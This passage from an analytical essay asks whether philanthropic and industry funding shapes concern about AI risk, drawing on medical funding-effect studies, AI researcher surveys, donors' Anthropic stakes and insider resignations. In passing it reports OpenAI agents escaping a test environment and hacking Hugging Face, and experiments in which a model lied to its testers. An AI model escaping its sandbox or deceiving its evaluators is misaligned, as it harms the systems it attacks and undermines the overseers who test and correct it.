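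The most useful cases would be people like Winkle, funded researchers who became less worried about AI and then either lost or kept their grants. Lists of grants such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt's can't show who lost one, because they leave out donors' refusals to renew. The alienated effective altruist complains about the movement's priorities, not about losing money. Open Philanthropy's original case for the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged "much room for debate" about giving it such a high priority. Disagreement was therefore at least respectable there in 2016, though that doesn't show whether it could get funding.

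People who stop worrying about AI may also find better-paid work elsewhere. A commenter on *casebash's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, worries that optimists about AI easily find financial opportunities that depend on their remaining optimistic. If so, a researcher might give up a grant for a larger salary at an AI company, and his departure would look like a punishment for dissent even though he left for better pay. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and it doesn't show whether the donors treat people who become less worried as the drug companies treated Winkle.

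### Evidence that would separate selection from persuasion

Selection and persuasion predict different things about people before, outside and after a grant.

| Evidence | If money only selects | If money persuades |
|---|---|---|
| What recipients wrote before they applied | Most were already worried | Many were not |
| Opinion in the whole profession | The worried share stays the same | The worried share rises |
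| Applicants who narrowly missed a grant | They stay as worried as those who narrowly got one | They end up less worried |
| People whose funding has ended | They stay worried | Some become less worried |

The early record, though limited, fits the view that money selected people who already agreed. Russell and the founders of MIRI were worried about AI risk before the large grants, and so were some of the effective altruists who won money in 2015. There is little public evidence about whether people who joined later were worried before they were funded.

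Some of this evidence would not be hard to collect. About eight of the projects funded in the 2015 competition were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Somebody could compare the researchers on those projects with the unfunded applicants ranked just below them. The two groups should have been much alike in 2015, so if the funded researchers are now far more worried about AI risk, the grants probably contributed. Eight projects are too few to show anything but a very large effect, and some of the unfunded applicants may have found money elsewhere, so the comparison would have to include later competitions too.

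Even a clear result would not show whether a grant persuaded someone by paying her to read the arguments, as the conference trip did for the doctor, or by making her afraid to reject them. To find out, a foundation could randomly assign researchers either five years' funding that they keep whatever they conclude or a grant that comes up for renewal every year. If both groups became equally worried, the fear of losing a grant would be a poor explanation. If only those facing renewal became worried, their worry would be much weaker evidence of danger.

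## How much sponsorship distorts research in other fields

Until a foundation runs an experiment like that, the best evidence about how sponsorship affects research comes from medicine. Researchers there have looked for about 25 years for a funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that they typically sort the trials of one class of drug by who paid and compare the outcomes. Medicine suits this method because most trial reports declare their funding, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to combine.

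### Drugs, tobacco smoke and soft drinks

The broadest summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues. It combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to draw a conclusion in the product's favour (1.19 to 1.51). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies drew a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

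Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the confidence interval was so wide (0.64 to 2.93) that sponsorship might have made no difference or a large difference in either direction.

Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because companies tend to run expensive trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work, while a university team may be testing a drug with less chance of success. Lundh and colleagues say that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a little stronger than their data allow, since nobody assigned the studies to sponsors at random.

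Some papers report the gap as an odds ratio, which makes the same difference look larger. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has figures for 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials that had no other funding (92 percent) and in 85 of the 106 that did (80 percent). Trials funded only by industry were therefore about 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor. But their odds of doing so were 279 to 24, compared with 85 to 21 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4). We can't tell from these figures how trials with no industry funding would have turned out.

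Reviews of passive smoking show a very large gap between authors with and without ties to the tobacco industry. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking isn't harmful, and authors with industry ties wrote 29 of those. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that industry ties multiplied the odds of this conclusion by 88.4, with a very wide confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5. If 10 percent of the other authors called passive smoking harmless, that ratio would mean about 91 percent of the authors with ties did so, with an interval of 65 to 98 percent.

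An author counted as having ties if they had taken the industry's money or joined in activities it sponsored. Some of these authors may have doubted the danger before the industry noticed them, in which case it selected them for their views without changing their minds. The effect is also larger than in drug trials because reviewers have more freedom. They have to decide which studies to trust and how to combine them, whereas a trial ends in a count of strokes or heart attacks.

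Research on food falls somewhere in between. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined work on milk, juice and soft drinks published from 1999 to 2003. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, gives the figures. Of 206 articles, 24 had money only from the drink's own industry, and 52 declared that they had no industry money. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the industry paid. Thirty-five studies tested a drink's effects by intervening, for instance in trials on people. None of the 16 with only industry money had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance of all seven unfavourable results falling among those 19 would be less than 1 percent.

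Rao found a much smaller gap, according to *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*. In Rao's analysis, industry-funded studies reported only 3.2 percent more positive findings, mostly because of studies of grains. The two results may not conflict, because a positive finding isn't always one that the sponsor wants. For example, a finding that soft drinks cause weight gain counts as positive, but a soft-drink company wouldn't want it.

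### How a well-run trial can still favour its sponsor

Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsored drug trials were no shoddier than the others. They saw no difference in how the studies randomised their patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely (1.05 to 1.50) to have satisfactory blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. Similarly, Barnes and Bero had two trained assessors grade the passive-smoking reviews without knowing who wrote them, and the grades didn't predict the reviews' conclusions once the analysis accounted for the authors' ties. Lisa Bero worked on both studies, so they aren't entirely independent.

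Medical Xpress (2017) gives the Cochrane team's list of the ways a sponsor can influence a study, from framing the question to "spin" in the conclusions. A sponsor could have influenced the doctor's blood-pressure trial (60 strokes against 90) in almost all of these ways without anyone faking a number.

The company might have chosen a convenient question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of food industry-sponsored research on problems such as obesity. About 40 percent of the projects were about lack of exercise and 10 percent were about highly processed food. Every project on exercise may have been excellent, but someone who read all the research would still get a skewed idea of what causes obesity.

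Or it might have chosen a weak comparator. Most patients want to know whether a new drug beats the one they already take. If a cheap old pill would have cut strokes to 55, 60 against 90 is an accurate result, but the new drug is still the wrong choice. The same article cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug.

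The measure of success matters too, as it did with the heart drugs Joel Morganroth tested. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, meaning measurements that stand in for what patients care about, such as cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks. Industry money supported at least 95 of the trials, but only 20 of those disclosed the sponsor's role. Readers who know only that a company funded a trial have reason to check for bias but don't know where to look.

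After the trial, the company's statisticians might count strokes at one year and at two, and report whichever looks better. The company might also run four trials and publish one, or make an unimpressive result sound better than it is. Lundh and colleagues found signs of this last practice. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

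"Just read the argument" is good advice against some of these problems. A careful reader can catch an overly hopeful conclusion by looking at the numbers, and she can spot a weak comparator if she knows what doctors normally prescribe. To catch a convenient analysis, she needs the plan that the researchers wrote beforehand. But reading one paper carefully won't reveal the three trials that nobody published, or the question that nobody asked. Bero complained in 2017 that no standard tool for judging studies treated industry sponsorship as a risk of bias in itself. A reader could therefore complete an official checklist and find nothing wrong with the kind of study that tends to favour its sponsor.

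C. S. Lewis's advice to do the sum works only when you have all the figures. Suppose a foundation pays ten teams to look for signs that AI models deceive their users, and one team to look for reasons why such deception would be easy to catch. Even if the ten teams' papers are flawless, anyone who reads all eleven papers will get a slanted picture. This doesn't matter for a sound proof, which doesn't depend on what else people have published. But hardly anyone believes in AI risk because of a single proof. Most people who accept it have weighed many considerations, and funding affected which ones they came across.

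### The charge that climate scientists follow the grants

Critics of climate science have made a similar accusation for decades. They say governments pay for most of the research, so climatologists exaggerate global warming to keep the grants coming. The motive isn't absurd, since there would be fewer jobs in studying warming if it had turned out to be trivial.

The accusation that climate scientists reported warming to win grants failed because people with the opposite interest found the same thing. Exxon's own scientists forecast warming from fossil fuels in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and their forecasts were roughly right. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the existing temperature records, started a new analysis at Berkeley, partly funded by a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. Muller's team found about as much warming as the earlier records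 showed, and he said publicly that he had changed his mind. The basic idea is also older than the grants, since the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet.

Conclusions about passive smoking varied with who funded the research, while conclusions about warming did not. Critics of climate science could point to a plausible motive for bias but never to a gap like the one Barnes and Bero measured, and a motive alone is weak evidence that research is biased.

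This doesn't show that funding left the rest of climate science unaffected. Grants may well have influenced which subjects climatologists chose, and forecasts of economic damage in 2100 depend on many more assumptions than a temperature record does. Some findings in AI safety can be checked, as the temperature record can. If researchers report that a model lied to its testers in an experiment, a sceptic with access to the model can repeat the experiment. Estimates of the chance of human extinction are more like the forecasts for 2100, but with less precedent to draw on, since economists have at least seen bad weather harm economies.

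### What an AI safety donor gains from a result

A drug company gains from a favourable trial by selling more of the drug. A philanthropist who pays for AI safety research has nothing comparable to sell. If his grantees proved that AI was harmless, he could spend the money on something else, and Coefficient Giving already funds a lot of other work. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026. It would still be a large foundation if nobody worried about AI.

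That makes Coefficient Giving a poor match for a tobacco company. But people can also want a result because it would prove them right. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation, was a bit sceptical of its interest in AI when he joined. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that its early bets on AI had "aged really well". He may be right, but it would be embarrassing for the foundation if they hadn't. The nonprofits that depend on its grants have more at stake, since many of them work only on AI.

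Donors do have a financial interest in AI, though not the one critics usually have in mind. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reposts part of a New York Times article on the Moskovitz stake, which would now be worth billions of dollars. The couple moved it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to say which nonprofit.

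Giving the shares away removes the personal profit, but whoever runs the nonprofit still has more to spend if the price rises. The price is likely to fall if lawmakers become alarmed enough to stop Anthropic from training new models, so the shares give donors a reason to play down the danger. Bass is right that a higher share price gives these donors more money to spend on warnings, but it also means they have more to lose if anybody acts on those warnings.

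Moskovitz doesn't seem to have let this stop him. On the day Anthropic listed, the Times quoted him saying that the company and its rivals should slow down. That is some evidence that he puts his worry ahead of the share price, though a statement from a former board observer was unlikely to move the price much.

The same interest will soon affect far more of the field's money. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price. The 20 percent they keep would be worth $28 billion, or an average of about $4 billion each. Anthropic also matches its 5,300 employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, though many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*,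 reports that the company listed its charitable giving as an expense in the figures it showed to prospective investors.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve, and lets the board add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Five percent of $1.5 trillion is $75 billion. If the baseline were the listing price, a 50 percent rise could take the fund to 7 percent of $2.25 trillion, or about $158 billion. Anthropic says the fund won't use these shares for lobbying or political giving, and its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, so little of this money may go to safety research. But any charity that hopes for some of it has a reason to want Anthropic to grow.

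TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If AI shares crash, the money for checking AI systems will shrink too, perhaps just when people most want them checked. A subtler problem when shares are doing well is that a damaging report could itself reduce the money available. A report that knocked 10 percent off Anthropic's share price would take $11 billion off the founders' pledge. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. No single nonprofit would bear much of that loss, so researchers probably won't worry much about moving the market. They may worry more about annoying donors they meet socially.

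The case of Redwood Research, the nonprofit in TNW's title, shows that it can be hard to tell even which conclusion a funder's interests would favour. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Berger told Smith that groups like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. So an organisation that depends on Coefficient Giving, whose founders had invested in Anthropic, was investigating Anthropic's main rival. A harsh report might help Anthropic by embarrassing OpenAI, or it might frighten customers away from both companies. Berger denies that his foundation is "the Anthropic Foundation", and nothing about the Redwood grant shows that it is.

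Nonprofits need the danger from AI to seem serious so that people will fund them, while donors with AI shares need it to seem manageable so that their shares don't fall. Both benefit if the public believes that AI could be catastrophic and that skilled researchers working alongside responsible companies can prevent it, but not if the public believes that there is nothing to worry about or that AI should be shut down entirely.

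Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) reports two examples that fit this pattern. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. He has argued for ways of getting companies to reduce risk "that don't slow them down". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt AI development, says Coefficient Giving won't fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. Neither example proves much, since Karnofsky's approach may be the one most likely to work, and foundations reject applicants for many reasons. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation even though it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

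Nonprofits vary in how they guard against funders' influence. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. A group that publishes a rule like METR's should get more trust, because outsiders can check whether it follows the rule.

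### How much to discount a sponsored conclusion

The drug figures support trusting sponsored studies moderately less than independent ones, but not dismissing them. Suppose a patient thinks a drug has a 50 percent chance of working, and that an independent study would favour it 80 percent of the time if it works and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. One favourable independent study should raise his confidence to 80 percent. Independent studies like this would favour drugs half the time overall, so at the Cochrane ratio of 1.34, sponsored ones would do so 67 percent of the time. If all the extra favourable results go to drugs that don't work, a favourable sponsored study should raise his confidence only to 60 percent. If as many as possible go to drugs that work, it should raise his confidence to 75 percent.

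A review by authors with tobacco industry ties that called passive smoking harmless was almost no evidence that it was. If 91 percent of such authors called it harmless when it was harmful, at most 100 percent would have done so had it been harmless. A reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that passive smoking was harmless should have raised that to 52 percent at most after finding one such review.

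The medical research doesn't show which of these figures to apply to AI safety. An experiment that counts how often a model misbehaves resembles a drug trial, so something like the moderate discount seems fair. An expert's overall estimate of the chance of extinction leaves as much room for judgment as a review of passive smoking, if not more. But philanthropists who fund AI safety have no product to protect, as the tobacco companies did, and some hold shares that give them a motive to play down the risk.

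A funding effect would also be hard to measure in AI safety. Measuring one requires a comparison group, which the beverage study had because 52 of its 206 articles declared no industry money. A similar study of AI safety would have to find researchers without a stake. Many of those who don't depend on Coefficient Giving work for AI companies, so comparing the two groups would measure the difference between two sponsors. Someone would also have to decide which results count as favourable. A drug company wants its drug to work, but a foundation might be pleased to hear either that the danger is greater than people thought or that its grantees have found a way to reduce it. The first finding would raise estimates of the risk, and the second would lower them.

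A narrower study could avoid most of this. Researchers could collect evaluations of Anthropic's safeguards and compare those by groups that take money from its shareholders or employees with those by groups that, like METR, refuse it. A favourable result would be easy to define, because everyone can agree on what Anthropic's shareholders would like to hear. If the funded groups' evaluations were more favourable, people should be more sceptical of those groups' reassurances, but not of their warnings.

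## Whether the concern is found where the money is not

If donors created concern about AI risk by paying for it, people they never paid should seldom share it. A few worried outsiders wouldn't undermine the critics' argument, since most ideas persuade some people who aren't paid to hold them. But if many ordinary AI researchers with no safety grant to lose also think AI could wipe out humanity, grants can't be the whole explanation.

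Funding can also influence people who don't receive it. A professor who has never applied to a foundation may still have read a funded reporter's article or shared an office with a funded colleague. So worry among people without funding counts heavily against the claim that people believe in the danger because of their grants, but much less against the claim that money spread the idea.

### What 1,580 AI researchers answered

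Katja Grace's project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest round, 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues took part. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest such survey at the time, although 2,778 people had answered the previous one. Alexander says that most of the 1,580 were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the respondents thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

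That last figure is weaker evidence of concern about AI risk than it sounds. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68 percent of machine learning researchers also wanted AI safety to have more priority, but the question described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who expects AI to cause only minor accidents could agree with that.

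The extinction question is more direct. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, explains how her team asked it in 2023, using nearly the same questions as in other years. Each researcher got one of three versions at random: one about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at any time, one about the next 100 years, and one about humans being unable to control AI. Everyone also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5 percent on three of the four questions and 10 percent on the other.

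Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023 between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave a chance of at least 10 percent. "Over half" in 2024 could therefore be a large rise or hardly any.

The longer record is more useful for judging the effect of money. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5 percent. Worldwide spending on AI safety was only about $9 million the following year. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), from AI Impacts, reports the same median six years later, after donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. If that money had been changing the minds of AI researchers in general, the median should have risen. A critic could say it would have fallen without the money, but would need evidence for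 that.

### Who paid for the survey

The respondents may not depend on safety donors, but AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article also quotes several researchers who thought the 2023 round was slanted towards alarm.

AI Impacts offered people $50 to take part in its survey, whatever they said, so the donors weren't paying for particular answers. But donors could have influenced the questions, and the critics mostly complain about those. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer because some questions required him to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher takes for granted. Tim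 van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well have had other worries.

Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers think extinction is a real possibility. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people assume. In the FAQ, she says there is little incentive to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. She also says that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then reintroduce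 bias.

Her point about the payments is good. The ease of finding money is less reassuring, since money may be easy to find partly because funders like the results. If the median had come out at one in a million, perhaps nobody would have paid for a second round. Still, van Erven's complaint about mechanisms doesn't show which way the answers are wrong. A respondent who can't picture how AI would kill everyone may give a lower number for that reason.

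The form of a question can greatly change the answers. Grace cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". As far as she knows, only one study has found this. She also doubts that people who meant 0.0001 percent would write 5 percent when they could have written 0 or 1. Her doubt seems right, but it doesn't explain the size of the gap. Until more people have been asked in both formats, the finding that over half said at least 10 percent is better evidence that researchers don't think extinction absurd than that they think it has a one-in-ten chance.

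### Who didn't answer

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received replies from 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses, or 15 percent. Neither Dietterich nor Mitchell was among the respondents. If people who think the danger is nonsense tend to ignore the survey, the respondents will look more worried than the profession as a whole is.

Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers to take a survey, and 250 of them are worried, meaning they would put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. If 30 percent of the worried researchers reply but only 10 percent of the other 750 do, there are 75 replies from each group. The response rate is 15 percent, and half of the respondents are worried, although only a quarter of the researchers invited are. In the worst possible case, where instead none of the non-respondents are worried, the 75 worried respondents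 would be only 7.5 percent of those invited.

Grace has evidence that the bias isn't severe. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3 percent said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was also 5 percent, so enthusiasts weren't responsible for the headline figure.

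*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a self-selected group, the audience for a debate at Harvard. Before anyone had spoken, their median answer was about 50 percent on a question adapted from Grace's survey for AI Impacts, where the median was 5 percent. Changes to the wording and two more years of progress in AI may explain part of the gap. But if most respondents to the AI Impacts survey had been the kind of people who attend a debate about extinction, its median would probably have been much higher.

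Grace's best defence of the sample also makes its answers weak evidence about the danger. Many of these researchers had barely considered the question before they put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, so it is unlikely that any donor persuaded them. But they may know how to train a neural network without having any idea whether companies could control a far more capable one.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a stronger connection between concern and familiarity with the field. The surveyed experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Someone worried about AI will say that people become concerned when they learn the arguments, while a critic will say that people who were already concerned read more about it, or that readers pick up the worry from the community that produces the material. The survey can't separate these explanations,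 for the same reason that counting the guests at Adam's party couldn't settle the question there.

### What a different team found

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers by a team at University College London. The team wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected what researchers think. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent of the 4,260 respondents said AI has more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent saw more risks.

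The team also asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threat was not the main answer. The team's summary, published by RAi UK as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". RAi UK is a publicly funded research programme, so effective altruists' money does not obviously explain either the question or the answer.

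Grace argues in her FAQ that this survey is weaker than hers because its response rate was 4 percent, outsiders can't fully inspect how the team chose whom to invite, and the team seems to have excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She has an obvious interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the response rate. With a rate that low, almost any pattern of answers could result from who chose to reply.

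The two results may both be right. Many drivers will say traffic if asked what bothers them most about driving, but hardly any of them will put their chance of ever having a serious crash at zero. Similarly, a team that wants to hear about extinction can ask how probable it is, while a team that wants to hear about something else can leave people to bring up extinction themselves. A funder's choice of question can therefore matter even if both teams report the answers honestly, and this is equally true of a funder who dislikes the whole subject.

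Even so, someone who really believed in a 10 percent chance of human extinction would presumably mention it when asked what worries them most. Perhaps many researchers think the danger is too distant to worry about now, or were thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction, a possibility Grace concedes. Or perhaps they gave the 10 percent figure only because they were asked for a number. AI risk concern includes the belief that the danger deserves serious attention now, and the London survey suggests that fewer researchers believe this than Alexander's figures imply.

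Both teams collected their answers in 2024, and opinion may have moved since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This survey is a worse test of the funding argument, though, because by then the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown themselves, and nearly all researchers would have heard about it.

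Many members of the general public, who get no grants, are worried about AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. This is evidence against the newsletter summary's claim that warnings of extinction had "failed to resonate with the public". The fear may be shallow, though, since 85 percent of the chatbot users in the same poll found chatbots helpful. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers.

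Public concern is still not good independent evidence. Most people have never examined the arguments, and they have been exposed to decades of films about murderous robots as well as whatever the donors paid for. Concern among officials in Washington would be even weaker evidence, because the donors' money is easiest to trace there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found a sizable minority who feared that humans would lose control of AI. These people don't need safety grants, but the think tanks that brief them may well have received them.

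### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. By then none of them needed a foundation for his career. In 2023, when he was 75, Hinton left Google to warn people about AI, and he put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio also began campaigning that year and said that AI could have a catastrophic impact, but LeCun isn't worried.

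Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google. But Google's money gave him no reason to frighten people, and he had less to gain from a grant than almost anyone in the field. He is a counterexample to the claim that everyone who fears extinction does so for money.

Bengio's later statements are a little less independent. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, with early backing from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, among others. That money can't have caused his 2023 warnings, which came before it. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which several governments support, and part of its secretariat is based at Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The report draws on many other people's research, but it isn't wholly independent evidence for someone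 who has already counted Bengio's view.

LeCun's view is evidence too. He runs an AI company worth about $3 billion, so he has a motive for staying calm about the risk, but he knows the technology as well as the other two. Anyone who gives weight to Hinton's view because of his expertise should also give weight to LeCun's, since he has a Turing Award as well.

These three men are a fair sample in one respect, which is that a prize committee grouped them in 2018 for inventing deep learning, not for their opinions about extinction. A donor or a documentary maker can choose experts who agree with them. But three people is a small sample, and they split two to one. Inventing deep learning also doesn't make someone good at predicting what governments and companies will do with it.

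### What it costs to resign

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. According to Alexander, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026, aged 27, after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his statement that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Departing employees usually keep the shares they have earned and lose the rest, so the exact loss is hard to know. But leaving then was expensive, because Anthropic was about two months away from going public at $1.5 trillion.

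Such a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because a liar would have less reason to make it. If Coxon had only wanted to make Anthropic's products sound powerful, he could have done it while his shares were still growing. But the strength of this evidence depends on the net loss, and a resignation can also bring fame, new friends and job offers. Kokotajlo's nonprofit now depends on people thinking the danger is serious. His refusal to sign is therefore better evidence of what he believed in 2024 than his statements today are of what he believes now.

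Sincerity is only limited evidence that a belief is true. Martyrs have died for religions that contradict each other, so some of them must have died for something false. Suppose that Joan's sister Ruth again starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that companies won't be able to control much more capable AI. She thinks a well-informed researcher picked at random would have a 60 percent chance of being sincerely worried if companies won't be able to control it, and a 30 percent chance if they will. Once she is certain that the researcher is sincerely worried, her estimate should rise to 33 percent, because 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.24) is one third. Whether he gave up $2 million or $200 million to convince her makes no difference, because a sacrifice can at most remove her doubt that he means it.

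People heard of Coxon because he quit, so he wasn't picked at random either. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If one in a thousand would resign over a danger that wasn't real, we should expect about five such resignations even if the company were perfectly safe. Alexander says dozens of people have left AI companies to warn about them or to campaign. To know what that shows, we'd also need to know how many people might have left but didn't, and how many looked at the same systems and stopped worrying. We hear less about them because people don't usually announce that they're staying.

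Ben Goertzel raised a different objection, that Coxon already belonged to the network of people who worry about AI and was afraid before he took the job. This matters if someone takes the resignation to mean that Coxon saw something terrifying at work. If his fear didn't change during his three years there, those years may have taught him little about whether it was justified. A change would be useful evidence. If he had put the chance of extinction at 5 percent when he joined and 30 percent when he left, something he saw might explain the difference.

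The objection doesn't make Coxon insincere or wrong. It even helps him against one version of the funding argument, since his fear came before either company's salary and so can't have been caused by it. But it does mean that he isn't the independent witness many people took him for. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher, who said that the accounts that first spread Coxon's posts belonged to the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies. Thayer's point concerns how Coxon became famous and has no bearing on why he was afraid.

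The same caution applies to those who backed him. Two days after the resignation, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano is a serious researcher, but he worked on safety with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2017 and later left to found a safety nonprofit. Anyone who knew his history could have predicted his worry. The new information was how soon he thought it might happen.

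Some insiders have spoken up at less personal sacrifice. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They are paid by companies that compete to go faster, so money from safety donors is unlikely to explain why they signed. But OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders signed too, and employees need little courage to agree with their bosses. The signers wanted the ability to slow down but didn't ask for a slowdown, and they wrote of systems that people might fail to understand or control without mentioning extinction.

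### Experiments, disclosures and forecasts

A witness's motives matter less when he can show others what he saw. Some of the evidence about AI can be shown this way, and funders have less influence over it than over an expert's opinion.

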